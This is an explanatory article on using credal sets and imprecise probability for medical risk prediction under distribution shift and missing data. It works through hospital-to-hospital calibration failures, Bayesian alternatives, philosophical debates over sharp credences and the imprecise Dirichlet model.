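# Credal sets and imprecise probability for medical prediction under distribution shift and missing data

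## Basic ideas: sets of probabilities, shift and missing data

A credal set is a set of probability distributions, used when the evidence does not single out one distribution. For example, a doctor might get a range of 15% to 28% for the chance of a disease instead of a single figure of 20%. Imprecise probability is the wider family of theories that represent uncertainty with sets or bounds instead of single numbers. In medicine, it is relevant to clinical prediction models, which are formulas and machine-learning systems that use a patient's record to estimate the risk of a diagnosis or an event. Researchers fit such a model to records from particular hospitals in particular years, but doctors then use it in other places, in later years, and on patients whose records are incomplete.

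### What one predicted risk takes for granted

Suppose a patient arrives at an emergency department short of breath, and a model built at another hospital puts the risk of a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, at 20%. Most people would read that number as a claim of calibration. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* explains that, if a model is calibrated, 20 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% should have the event. This claim is about a group of patients, and a model can be calibrated in one group and badly miscalibrated in another.

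*Validation of 30-Day Pediatric Hospital Readmission Risk Prediction Models* tested three models of a child's risk of returning to hospital within 30 days at 47 other hospitals. One model was adequately calibrated at 3 of the 47, and the other two at 9 each. The same model underestimated risk across the whole range at one hospital and overestimated it at another, so no single correction would have fixed it everywhere.

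The 20% also depends on what the record contains. If the model takes a blood test result as input and nobody ran the test, the software has to fill in a value or predict without one. Either way, the result is right only under some assumption about why the test is missing.

### A set of distributions over diagnoses

Suppose the breathless patient has exactly one of three conditions, and three hospitals have each worked out how often patients with this record have each condition.

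| | Heart failure | Pneumonia | Embolism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 (where the model comes from) | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Hospital 2 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Hospital 3 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.28 |

The patient is at a fourth hospital, and nothing shows which row fits it best. A credal set $Q$ on a finite set of diagnoses is a non-empty set of distributions $p$, each of which gives every diagnosis a probability so that the probabilities add up to one. Most authors also want $Q$ to be closed (it includes its own boundary) and convex (it includes every weighted average of its members), although *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) points out that the definition itself does not require convexity. The lower and upper probability of an event $A$ are the smallest and largest values that members of the set give it:

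$$\underline{P}(A)=\min_{p\in Q}p(A),\qquad \overline{P}(A)=\max_{p\in Q}p(A).$$

The lower and upper probabilities of embolism are 0.15 and 0.28. Each can be calculated from the other bound for the opposite event, since $\overline{P}(A)=1-\underline{P}(\text{not }A)$. The lowest probability of no embolism is 0.72, at hospital 3, so the upper probability of embolism is 1 − 0.72 = 0.28.

Expectations work the same way. If $f(y)$ is a number attached to each diagnosis $y$, then

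$$\underline{E}(f)=\min_{p\in Q}\sum_y p(y)f(y),\qquad \overline{E}(f)=\max_{p\in Q}\sum_y p(y)f(y).$$

If heart failure means ten days in hospital, pneumonia six and embolism five, the expected stay is 7.6 days under the first row, 8.25 under the second and 6.92 under the third. The lower expectation is therefore 6.92 days and the upper 8.25. A probability is the special case of an expectation in which $f$ equals one on the event and zero elsewhere. Each expectation has to use one distribution throughout. The upper probabilities of the three diagnoses are 0.60, 0.42 and 0.28, which add up to 1.30, so they do not form a distribution. *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (González-García, Chau and colleagues, 2026) notes that the bounds on single events also lose information, because two different credal sets can share them.

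The convex set has infinitely many members, but the three rows suffice for all these calculations because they are its extreme points, the members that are not averages of other members. Every other member is a mixture $w_1p_1+w_2p_2+w_3p_3$ with non-negative weights that add up to one. Its probability for embolism is the same mixture of 0.20, 0.15 and 0.28, so it must lie between 0.15 and 0.28. This shortcut relies on the quantity being linear in the probabilities. Entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, is not linear, so its maximum may lie in the interior of the set, and finding it takes an iterative search. When the set is defined by inequalities instead of a list of members, linear programming, a standard method for optimising under such constraints, finds the bounds on an expectation.

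With only two outcomes, embolism or no embolism, one number describes a distribution, and a closed convex credal set is a stretch of the line from 0 to 1:

```
0     0.15  0.28                                  1
|-------●=====●-----------------------------------|
```

A point on this line is an ordinary probability. The whole line is a vacuous set, which excludes no probability. With three diagnoses, the line becomes a triangle, and each corner represents certainty of one diagnosis. The three hospitals' probabilities are the corners of a smaller triangle inside it.

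*Structured Credal Learning* (Venkatesh, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2026) interprets the mixtures in a way that suits medicine. The new hospital's patients may be a blend of the known populations in unknown proportions, and the convex set contains exactly the possible blends. It does not contain a hospital whose population is not such a blend. The set can also contain distributions that break an independence found in every original source, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) explains. Suppose two findings are independent at each of two hospitals, and each finding has probability 1/3 at one hospital and 2/3 at the other. In an equal blend, both findings occur together with probability 5/18, while independence would require 1/4.

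### Which diagnoses remain

One diagnosis dominates another if it is more probable under every distribution in the set. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, write the condition for $y$ to dominate $y'$ as

$$\inf_{p\in Q}\frac{p(y)}{p(y')}>1.$$

A non-dominated class is a diagnosis that no other diagnosis beats in this way. A set-valued prediction lists all the non-dominated classes instead of a single best one.

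In every row of the table, pneumonia is more probable than embolism (0.35 against 0.20, 0.25 against 0.15, 0.42 against 0.28), so pneumonia dominates embolism. Comparing only their ranges would miss this, because the ranges overlap (0.25 to 0.42 and 0.15 to 0.28), so the comparison has to be made within each distribution. Neither heart failure nor pneumonia dominates the other, because heart failure is more probable at hospitals 1 and 2 and pneumonia is more probable at hospital 3. The prediction is therefore the pair {heart failure, pneumonia}. Averaging the three rows would have put heart failure first at 0.45 and hidden the disagreement between hospitals.

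Embolism remains possible even though it is not in the predicted pair. Its probability may be as high as 28%, and an untreated clot can kill. Dominance compares only probabilities, so the harm of a missed case has to be accounted for later, through a decision rule. A prediction that names a single diagnosis can also be very uncertain. If hospital 1's row were known to be correct, the prediction would be heart failure alone, with a 55% chance of being wrong. Conformal prediction sets, which are built from a model's past errors, are meant to contain the true diagnosis at a guaranteed rate, but the pair here has no such guarantee.

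### Two kinds of uncertainty

Even a doctor who knew that hospital 3's row applied would not know whether this patient has a clot. This uncertainty, which remains when the true probabilities are known, is called aleatoric. Uncertainty about which row applies is epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of knowledge, and records from the fourth hospital could reduce it. In a credal set, the randomness within each distribution represents the aleatoric uncertainty, and the extent of the set represents the epistemic uncertainty.

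The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the information a model uses. The clot is either present or absent when the patient arrives, and a CT scan would usually show which, so the uncertainty is aleatoric only relative to a record without the scan. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the similar example of two groups that overlap on one measurement but separate when a second is added. They add that extra measurements make a model harder to fit, which raises epistemic uncertainty unless the amount of data also grows.

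### How hospitals and years differ

Distribution shift is a difference in distribution between a model's training data and the data it is applied to. The joint distribution of a patient's features $x$ and outcome $y$ factors in two ways, $p(x,y)=p(x)\,p(y\mid x)=p(y)\,p(x\mid y)$, and the three standard kinds of shift differ in which factor changes.

Prevalence shift, also called label shift, is a change in $p(y)$, how common the disease is, while the signs seen in diseased and in healthy patients stay the same. Consider a test that detects 90% of cases and correctly clears 90% of healthy people. After a positive result, the risk of disease is 50% in a clinic where one patient in ten has it, and about 16% where one in fifty does. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* calls prevalence the most obvious difference between sites, but argues that the real difference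 is in the prevalence of a disease's causes. If so, the signs of the disease may also change between sites, because pneumonia from a winter virus and pneumonia from inhaled food may not look alike.

Covariate shift is a change in $p(x)$, the mix of patients, while the risk for given features stays the same. For example, a specialist heart centre receives patients with higher levels of NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* gives this example and states that predicted risks would rise there without a matching rise in events. Under pure covariate shift, that could happen only if the model was already wrong about such patients, perhaps because its training data included few of them. Otherwise, the risk at a given NT-proBNP level has changed, which is called concept shift.

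Concept shift is a change in $p(y\mid x)$, the risk for given features. For example, at a hospital that treats worsening patients earlier, fewer patients with the same vital signs deteriorate. Real changes are seldom of only one kind. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* classifies the effect of COVID-19 on forecasts of hospital occupancy as concept drift, but it also describes admissions moving towards higher-risk patients, which is a change in the patient mix.

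### Why a value is missing

Values are missing at random (MAR) if the chance that they are missing depends only on what the record shows. For example, a ward might measure lactate, a blood sign of poor circulation, only in patients whose recorded blood pressure is low. Values are missing not at random (MNAR) if the chance that they are missing depends on the unseen values themselves, even given everything in the record. If a doctor skips the lactate test because the patient looks well, and nobody records that impression, the unmeasured values will tend to be normal. This is common in hospital data. *Methods for Addressing Missingness in Electronic Health Record Data* notes that how often staff measure something is often linked to how abnormal they expect it to be.

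Whether data are missing at random (MAR) depends on which variables the analysis includes as well as on the patients. In an example from *Methods for Addressing Missing Patient-Reported Outcome Data in Longitudinal Clinical Trials*, dialysis patients with low health scores at month 4 tend to drop out of a trial. If an analysis of month 12 leaves out the month-4 scores, the missing values are missing not at random, but an analysis that includes those scores may be able to treat them as MAR.

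How much can hang on this? A small example by de Cooman and Zaffalon, in *Updating beliefs with incomplete observations*, shows it. A disease affects 1% of people, a test detects it without error, and one patient's result is missing. Let $m_1$ be the chance that a positive result goes missing and $m_0$ the chance that a negative one does. Then

$$P(\text{disease}\mid\text{result missing})=\frac{0.01\,m_1}{0.01\,m_1+0.99\,m_0}.$$

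Under MAR, $m_1$ and $m_0$ are equal and the risk stays at 1%. If every positive result and one in a hundred negative results go missing, the risk is about 50%. If nothing is known about $m_1$ and $m_0$, the risk can lie anywhere from 0 to 1, and de Cooman and Zaffalon accept that conclusion. Only information about how results go missing can narrow the range, so more patients with complete records would not help.

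### Where the idea comes from, and what it is not

The economist John Maynard Keynes argued in 1921 that some probabilities have no numerical value and that some pairs of probabilities cannot be compared. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix*, the philosopher Isaac Levi developed the theory of convex credal sets from the 1970s on. Levi held that even a person with perfectly clear opinions may lack the evidence to justify an exact number. The term "imprecise probability" spread largely through the work of the statistician Peter Walley, whose 1991 book built a full theory of statistics on such models. Walley interpreted a lower probability as the highest rate at which a person is willing to bet on an event. Robust Bayesian statistics uses much the same mathematics but assumes that one correct distribution exists, even though nobody can identify it exactly.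 It therefore keeps only the conclusions that hold for every candidate distribution. This robust Bayesian reading is usually more natural for clinical risks, because people can later count the share of a hospital's patients who have an embolism.

A range of risks differs from a confidence interval, which allows for chance in the sample but assumes that the next patient comes from the same population. Suppose that hospital 1 had seen 10,000 patients with this same record, 2,000 of them with an embolism. The 95% confidence interval for the risk would run from about 19.2% to 20.8%, and the 28% risk at hospital 3 lies far outside it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with a coin. Tosses give an interval for its bias, but the interval is of little use if somebody may swap the coin. A credal set can start from a confidence interval and then be widened to include other hospitals. The widening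 depends on judgement about which hospitals are plausible, and it has no coverage rate of its own.

A closer alternative to a set of probabilities is a probability distribution over them, which gives each member of the set a weight. With equal weights on the three hospitals, the average risk of embolism is 21%, but that average alone doesn't show how much the risks differ. Similarly, a coin known to be fair and a coin about which nothing is known both have an average probability of one half. *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (Chau, Caprio and Muandet, 2025) is among the works that argue, for this reason, that a single distribution cannot separate indifference from ignorance. Defenders of ordinary probability reply that the two coins differ in how much we learn from a toss, since one toss barely changes our opinion about the coin known to be fair but greatly changes our opinion about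 the other. That is correct, and a user who keeps the whole weighted distribution, not just its average, keeps this information.

The linguist and philosopher Daniel Lassiter objects to using sets of probabilities at all. As Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe his objection, data can't narrow a set of all possible starting opinions, because some of them are too extreme for any finite amount of data to shift, while a smaller set needs a sharp and somewhat arbitrary boundary. The imprecise Dirichlet model, a restricted set of starting opinions about counts, avoids the first problem but has the second. Putting weights on the possible risks instead can also be arbitrary. A flat distribution over the risk is not flat over the odds, so even "no preference" depends on the scale. Records from fifty comparable hospitals can support weights, and a distribution over risks then holds more information than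 a set alone. But if only three hospitals have records and the prediction is for a fourth that nobody has studied, the weights would be mostly made up.

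## Deciding whether one calibrated probability is enough

Most prediction models already give a single risk estimate, which is easier to use than a range. If that estimate is calibrated, a hospital may reasonably ask why it would need a range as well.

### What calibration promises

Let $r(x)$ be the risk that a model assigns to a patient with record $x$, and let $Y=1$ mean that the event happens. The model is calibrated in a population with distribution $P$ if, for every risk $r$ that it assigns,

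$$P(Y=1\mid r(X)=r)=r.$$

Calibration requires only that a predicted probability match the average risk of all the patients who receive it, so patients with very different risks can receive the same prediction. A model that assigned every patient the hospital's overall event rate would be perfectly calibrated, but it would not distinguish high-risk patients from low-risk ones.

Suppose a model predicts a 20% risk of an event for each of 1,000 patients at its home hospital. Half of them have a true risk of 10% and half have a true risk of 30%, but nothing in the records distinguishes the two groups. About 50 + 150 = 200 patients have the event, so the model is calibrated. A second hospital has only higher-risk patients. The model still predicts 20% there, but about 300 of every 1,000 patients have the event, so the prediction is ten percentage points too low. If a share $w$ of patients is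 higher-risk, the event rate is $0.10+0.20w$, and the interval from 10% to 30% contains that rate for every $w$. The interval also contains each patient's own risk, which is never 20%, even at the home hospital. Hüllermeier and Waegeman similarly note that a patient wants to know how reliable a diagnostic result is in her own case, not on average.

But the home records alone cannot produce this interval. Two hundred events in 1,000 patients fit a single type at 20% risk, or two equally common types at 0% and 40%, just as well as they fit types at 10% and 30%. Evidence from elsewhere has to show that the types exist and roughly what their risks are. If that evidence is available, recording each patient's type may be better than using the interval. The model could then predict 10% for one type and 30% for the other, and a change in the mix of types would not harm its calibration.

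Many models in use have not been shown to be calibrated even on average. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, a systematic review, found that researchers had assessed calibration in only a third of the implemented models. It gives the example of a model that ranks patients very well but adds ten percentage points to every low risk. A patient with a true risk of 0.1% then gets a predicted risk of 10.1%, enough to trigger treatment if the threshold is 10%.

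### How far calibration moves in a new hospital

To measure calibration in new patients, researchers usually fit the line

$$\text{logit}\,P(Y=1)=a+b\,\text{logit}\,r,\qquad \text{logit}\,r=\ln\frac{r}{1-r}.$$

Perfect calibration gives an intercept $a$ of 0 and a slope $b$ of 1. A positive intercept means the predicted risks are too low overall, and a slope below 1 means they are too extreme. Researchers often estimate the intercept with the slope fixed at 1 and call the result calibration-in-the-large.

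*A clinical-deep learning model for prolonged length of stay* reports an external validation of this kind. The model predicts which patients will stay in hospital unusually long after a repair done from inside the aorta, the body's main artery. In the hospital where the researchers developed it, calibration was almost perfect, with an intercept of 0.005 and a slope of 1.007. In a second hospital the intercept was 1.633 (95% confidence interval 0.905 to 2.361). This multiplies the odds by about five, so with the slope at 1, a predicted risk of 20% corresponds to an actual risk of about 56% (38% to 73%). The slope was 0.859, not significantly different from 1, so the error was mostly that predicted risks were too low overall. The researchers suggest differences in care around the operation, discharge policies and referral patterns as possible causes.

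A credal set would have helped here only if it had been very wide. An interval from 10% to 30% would have missed the second hospital's rate, as the single number did.

Models can also overestimate risk. In *External validation and updating of NTCP models for radiation pneumonitis*, a model of lung inflammation after radiotherapy had a calibration slope of 1.133 in 100 outside patients, but its intercept was −1.043, which turns a predicted 40% into about 19%. The model ranked patients by risk as well as it had before. *The MAGENTA Model for Individual Prediction of In-Hospital Mortality* reports an error that is harder to correct. Among patients admitted with a flare-up of chronic lung disease, the model predicted a third more deaths than occurred, and its slope was 0.536, so lowering every risk by the same amount on the logit scale would not have fixed it.

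Good calibration in the development data is weak evidence against such errors. *Development of a nomogram for identifying prevalent medication discrepancy* notes that its model's calibration intercept and slope in those data are 0 and 1 by construction. When the researchers left out each of four dialysis centres in turn, the intercepts in the omitted centres ranged from −2.869 to 1.441. Each centre had only 70 to 100 patients, so some of that spread is due to chance.

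### What a Bayesian prediction keeps

A Bayesian analysis puts weights on the possible models $\theta$ before seeing the data $D$ (the prior) and adjusts them according to how well each model fits the data (the posterior). Its prediction is an average over the posterior:

$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid D)\,d\theta.$$

Suppose the new hospital treats only one of the two patient types, and nobody knows which. With equal weights, the prediction is 20% again (0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.30), although no patient in that hospital has a risk of 20%.

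The full posterior still contains both risks and their weights, so it determines how new data will change the prediction. If the first local patient has the event, the weight on 30% rises from 0.5 to 0.75 and the prediction rises to 25%. If the risk had been known to be 20%, one patient would not have changed the prediction. The coin with a known bias and the coin with an unknown bias differ in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this resistance to change "resiliency".

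The posterior cannot supply a reason for the equal weights. The home hospital's records are equally probable whichever type the new hospital treats, so they leave the weights where they were, however many records there are. Only local patients can move them:

| Prior weight on the 30% type | No local patients | 10 patients, 3 events | 50 patients, 15 events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12.0% | 16.8% | 29.9% |
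| 0.5 | 20.0% | 26.5% | 30.0% |
| 0.9 | 28.0% | 29.5% | 30.0% |

A credal set that allowed every weight from 0.1 to 0.9 would give the range between the top and bottom rows. The choice of weight matters a great deal before any local patients arrive, but hardly at all after fifty. However, the agreement in the last column relies on the assumption that the risk is either 10% or 30%. If the true risk were 45%, all three rows and the credal set would still settle at 30%, because varying the weights does not add the missing model.

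### Hierarchical models, sensitivity analysis and recalibration

Bayesians need not guess the weights if other hospitals have records. A hierarchical model gives each hospital $j$ its own shift $\alpha_j$ on the logit scale and treats the shifts as draws from one distribution, for example

$$\text{logit}\,p_j=\text{logit}\,r+\alpha_j,\qquad \alpha_j\sim N(0,\tau^2).$$

We can estimate $\tau$ from the records, and the fitted distribution then gives a range of risks for an unstudied hospital. With $\tau=0.5$ and a central risk of 20%, 95% of hospitals would have a true risk between about 9% and 40%. *Clustered flexible calibration plots for binary outcomes using random effects modeling* applies the idea to whole calibration curves, with prediction intervals for a hypothetical new hospital. Such an interval serves most of the purposes of a credal set and also has a probability attached. However,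 the user has to assume that the new hospital resembles a random draw from the same population of hospitals, and that the records cover enough hospitals to estimate $\tau$.

The second condition often fails. *Perinatal risk assessment in pregnancies complicated by early‐onset fetal growth restriction* tested a model by leaving out one hospital at a time. The slope was consistent across hospitals, but the researchers attributed 83.4% of the observed variation in calibration-in-the-large to real differences rather than chance. Most of this variation came from one hospital with few patients, and it disappeared in an analysis of only three hospitals, so the estimate of $\tau$ is not much better than a guess.

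Sometimes a single probability stays very well calibrated across locations. *Developing and validating the CE-MACE model* tested, region by region, a prediction of heart attacks and similar events in the year after a flare-up of chronic lung disease. The pooled calibration slope was 0.999 and calibration-in-the-large was −0.006. Testing across regions within one dataset is less demanding than testing at an outside hospital, but a credal set would have added little in this case.

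In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst repeats the calculation with several priors and checks whether the conclusion changes. The table above is a small example. If the analyst reports the highest and lowest answers, the result is effectively a credal set. But doctors tend to see one number on the screen, while the sensitivity analysis stays in a technical appendix.

Local recalibration is the most direct alternative. The hospital collects outcomes for its own patients, estimates $a$ and $b$, and uses them to correct every prediction. In the hospital with only the higher-risk type, $a=0.54$ and $b=1$ turn the 20% into the correct 30%. A precise correction requires many patients. If 30 of the first 100 have the event, the 95% confidence interval runs from 21% to 39%, which is almost as wide as the interval from 10% to 30% that it replaces. With 300 events in 1,000 patients, it runs from 27%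 to 33%. Recalibration is therefore the better choice for a large hospital with a common outcome, but it helps little in the first months or for a rare disease.

Correcting the level and slope also keeps patients in the same order of risk, provided the slope is positive. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes a model that predicts coronary aneurysms, bulges in the heart's arteries, in children with Kawasaki disease. The model overestimated risk in a second group of 443 patients, 43 of whom had the event, and the researchers compared it with a recalibrated version. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random patient with the event above a random patient without it, was only 0.689 in that group, and correcting the level and slope could not raise it.

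Retraining a model locally does not make its output a probability either. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a commercial warning score for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in 227,091 hospital visits. Each of the four health systems had tuned the model on its own past patients, yet the threshold that caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100. Different patient mixes could explain that range, but at the system where the threshold was 37, only 14% of the scores at or above it came from stays that went on to sepsis. A doctor who read the scores as percentages would have expected at least 37%.

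### Should a rational person have exact probabilities?

Some philosophers reject sets of probabilities for a more basic reason. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that a perfectly rational person always has exact degrees of belief, or sharp credences, however thin the evidence. Take a claim $H$, such as that it will rain tomorrow, and a person whose probability for it is the range from 10% to 80%. This person cares only about money and is about to receive two offers, one straight after the other:

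| | $H$ true | $H$ false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | lose $10 | win $15 |
| Bet B | win $15 | lose $10 |

Accepting both bets brings in $5 whatever happens, so it is foolish to refuse both. Someone with a single probability $p$ would never do so, because bet A has an expected value of $15-25p$, which is positive below 60%, and bet B has $25p-10$, which is positive above 40%. For the person with the range, the expected value of bet A is anywhere from −$5 to $12.50, and that of bet B anywhere from −$7.50 to $10. Many decision rules for credal sets permit this person to refuse each bet and so miss the sure $5.

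Elga considers the ways to forbid refusing both bets. The person could bet according to the midpoint, 45%, but then a ticket that pays $100 if $H$ is true would be worth exactly $45, and the range was meant to avoid that exactness. Refusing bet A could narrow the range to between 60% and 80%, but then the person would change their mind about the rain without any new evidence. Or the person could follow a rule about plans or whole sequences of choices, under which refusing bet A commits them to taking bet B. Elga objects that bet B has the same payoffs whether or not somebody offered bet A first, and the person cares only about the payoffs.

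One reply defeats the argument as first stated. Suppose the person looks ahead and always picks the option whose lowest expected value is highest. If they accept bet A, they will accept bet B too, because both bets together guarantee $5, while bet A alone has a lowest expected value of −$5. If they refuse bet A, they will also refuse bet B, whose lowest expected value is −$7.50, and end with nothing. They therefore accept bet A at the start. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, proves that a person who follows this rule never refuses both bets, provided they expect to remember the first choice and to choose rationally at the second. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, accepted that the rule escapes his criticism, but noted that it sometimes requires a person to pay to avoid relevant information. That is a serious defect in medicine,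 where a doctor should not give anything up to avoid seeing a test result. Chandler also shows that more permissive rules do allow a person to refuse both bets. One of these is the rule that keeps non-dominated diagnoses on the list, since it rejects an option only if another is better under all the distributions.

Others deny that refusing both bets is a problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele defend decision rules that permit this without requiring it. The encyclopedia adds that Elga's reasoning would also rule out the existence of goods that people cannot rank against each other, which seems too strong. In *Credal Dilemmas* (2014), Sarah Moss goes further and treats choices over time as evidence for imprecise credences.

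James Joyce argues for credal sets from evidence instead of bets. He distinguishes the balance of evidence (which outcome it favors) from its weight (how much of it there is). A coin known to be fair and a coin of unknown bias both get 50%, but only the fair coin's 50% rests on much evidence. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, resiliency, or how little a probability would change with new evidence, does not explain why someone might reasonably prefer to bet on the fair coin. Adding a bonus for resiliency would depart from standard decision theory as much as a credal set does.

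One limit of Joyce's argument is that the width of a range is a poor measure of the weight of evidence. Two reliable witnesses who contradict each other leave a wide range despite plenty of evidence, and new evidence can even widen a range, which is called dilation. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016), in *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, also argue that credal sets conflict with Joyce's other view, that accuracy makes credences rational.

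Elga's conclusion matters less for a hospital because it concerns perfectly rational agents, and he grants that some of the rules he rejects for them could still guide people who are not perfectly rational. He also allows that several exact probabilities may be rational on the same evidence. One analyst could then rationally choose 12% for the new hospital and another 28%, but being exact would not make either number calibrated. Elga's betting example is still relevant in practice, because a hospital that acts on ranges one step at a time may end up with a combination of tests and treatments that is worse than an available alternative whatever the truth is. The hospital should therefore settle its rule for the whole sequence in advance. Joyce's point is strongest where there are no comparable hospitals from which to estimate the weights.

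### When a single probability suffices

Any one of the following is usually enough to justify a single number.

1. **The action is the same across the plausible range.** If doctors treat above a risk of 5%, every value from 10% to 30% leads to treatment. With a threshold of 15%, the 20% would hide a real choice. This check needs only a rough range, so it is a sensible place to start.
2. **The hospital has recent outcomes of its own.** After any recalibration, the confidence interval for patients near the treatment threshold should be narrow enough to settle the decision. The Kawasaki researchers calculated that they needed at least 330 patients and 33 events just to test their model.
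3. **Many comparable hospitals have tested the model, and it varied little between them.** The new hospital also has to resemble them. The MAGENTA researchers checked this by training a second model to tell development patients from validation patients. It reached an AUC of 0.65, where 0.5 would have meant that it could not tell them apart. A difference that nobody records, like the two hidden patient types, could pass such a check unnoticed.
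4. **The question is about a total in a population where the model is calibrated.** To plan beds for the 1,000 patients at the home hospital, 200 expected events is the right figure, and the hidden types do not matter.

Whether one probability is enough also depends on how soon the doctor must decide. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that the source of the uncertainty may be irrelevant when someone must decide immediately. A doctor who must decide now whether to treat, and who has defensible weights, can act on the average. If the doctor can order another test or ask a specialist, it helps to know whether the 20% describes a well-studied risk or an average of 10% and 30%.

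## Building the set from priors and patient counts

A credal set has to change as doctors learn more about the current patient and as the hospital accumulates outcomes from earlier patients.

### Updating every member

Suppose the breathless patient also has a sharp pain on breathing in. The standard way to update a credal set, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, is to apply Bayes' rule to each member separately. If $E$ is the new information, the updated set is

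$$Q_E=\{\,p(\cdot\mid E): p\in Q,\ p(E)>0\,\}.$$

Say that this pain occurs in 10% of patients with heart failure, 30% of those with pneumonia and 60% of those with an embolism, at every hospital. The three hospitals' rows then become:

| | Heart failure | Pneumonia | Embolism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Hospital 2 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Hospital 3 | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.52 |

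The range for embolism rises from 15–28% to 40–52%. Embolism, which was not on the list before, is now the only non-dominated class because it is the most probable diagnosis in every row. The three rows are still enough for the calculation because Bayes' rule turns any mixture of the old rows into a mixture of the new ones.

The rule does not compare the members with each other. The pain had a probability of 32% under hospital 3's row and 23% under hospital 2's, which is mild evidence that the patient comes from a population like hospital 3's. A Bayesian with weights on the rows would shift some weight to hospital 3's row. The rule uses no weights and drops a row only if the pain had a probability of zero under it.

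### From counts to an interval

The three rows treat each hospital's rates as known. Often a hospital has only counts: of $N$ earlier patients with this record, $n_j$ had diagnosis $j$. Let $\theta_j$ be the unknown long-run rate of diagnosis $j$. A common prior for such rates is the Dirichlet distribution, whose density is

$$f(\theta)\propto\prod_j \theta_j^{\,s\mu_j-1}.$$

The prior means $\mu_j$ are the rates expected before any data, and the prior strength $s$ determines how firmly the prior holds to them. The counts have a likelihood proportional to $\prod_j\theta_j^{\,n_j}$. Multiplying the two adds the exponents, so the posterior is another Dirichlet distribution, with $n_j+s\mu_j$ in place of $s\mu_j$. Its mean, which is also the probability that the next patient has diagnosis $j$, is

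$$\frac{n_j+s\mu_j}{N+s}=\frac{N}{N+s}\cdot\frac{n_j}{N}+\frac{s}{N+s}\,\mu_j .$$

The prior therefore counts for as much as $s$ imaginary patients.

Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model fixes $s$ but allows every possible choice of the prior means. Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, describes the procedure: update each prior in the set, then take the lowest and highest answers. The lowest comes from letting $\mu_j$ approach 0 and the highest from letting it approach 1, so for a diagnosis with $n$ cases the interval is

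$$\left[\frac{n}{N+s},\ \frac{n+s}{N+s}\right].$$

The interval runs from the case where none of the imaginary patients has the diagnosis to the case where all of them do. Its width is $s/(N+s)$, which starts at 1 and shrinks as the number of observed patients, $N$, grows.

| Events | $s=1$ | $s=2$ | $s=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in 10 patients | 0–9% | 0–17% | 0–50% |
| 2 in 10 patients | 18–27% | 17–33% | 10–60% |
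| 200 in 1,000 patients | 20.0–20.1% | 20.0–20.2% | 19.8–20.8% |

Two events in 10 patients and 200 in 1,000 both give an estimated risk of 20%, but with $s=2$ the interval for the 10 patients is more than 80 times as wide as the interval for the 1,000, a difference that the single estimate doesn't show.

The interval also doesn't depend on how finely the hospital divides its diagnoses. A uniform prior treats all combinations of rates as equally likely. If two of ten patients have a diagnosis, this prior gives it a probability of 25% when the only alternative is "something else" and 15% when the list has ten diagnoses. The imprecise Dirichlet interval is 17% to 33% in both cases. *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* (Bradley, 2022) uses this property to argue for sets of priors, since no single prior can be indifferent between diagnoses under every way of dividing them.

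The interval bounds the average of each posterior and leaves out the spread around that average, so it is not a confidence interval, though it is easy to misread as one. With $s=2$, the range from the lowest 2.5% point to the highest 97.5% point of all the posteriors is about 2% to 61% for the small sample and 18% to 23% for the large one. Both ranges are far wider than the intervals in the table.

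The same omission affects predictions. In credal decision trees, which sort patients into groups and apply the interval within each group, one diagnosis dominates another if it has at least $s$ more cases, as Moral-García, Benítez and Abellán (2023) explain in *Upgrading the Fusion of Imprecise Classifiers*. With $s=2$, a group with five cases of heart failure, four of pneumonia and one of embolism gives the prediction {heart failure, pneumonia}. That seems sensible. But a group with 502 cases of heart failure and 500 of pneumonia gives heart failure alone, although the difference could easily be chance. (The naive credal classifier also uses these intervals, and assumes that findings are independent given the diagnosis.)

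### Choosing the strength of the prior

According to Bernard, the model learns too quickly as $s$ approaches 0, so that a single patient with an embolism would imply a risk of 100%, and it learns nothing as $s$ approaches infinity. *Practical Robust Estimators for the Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (2009) reports that Walley suggested a value between 1 and 2. It also lists the strengths of the classic "uninformative" priors, which are 0, 1 or 2 when there are only two outcomes. The interval with $s=2$ therefore contains the answers from all of those priors, which is a good reason to choose 2 when the question is whether the event happens. This reason no longer applies with ten diagnoses, because the uniform prior then has a strength of 10.

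The usual values of $s$ can fail badly for rare events when the prior contains some information. Troffaes, Walter and Kelly (2013), in *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models*, studied how often several backup components break down together. In their example, 35 of 36 failures involved one component, one involved two, and none involved three. The prior put the chance of a triple failure at no more than 1.5%. With $s=2$, the 36 failures cut that upper bound to less than 0.1%, a drop the researchers considered much too fast. A hospital that has not seen a rare complication would have the same problem.

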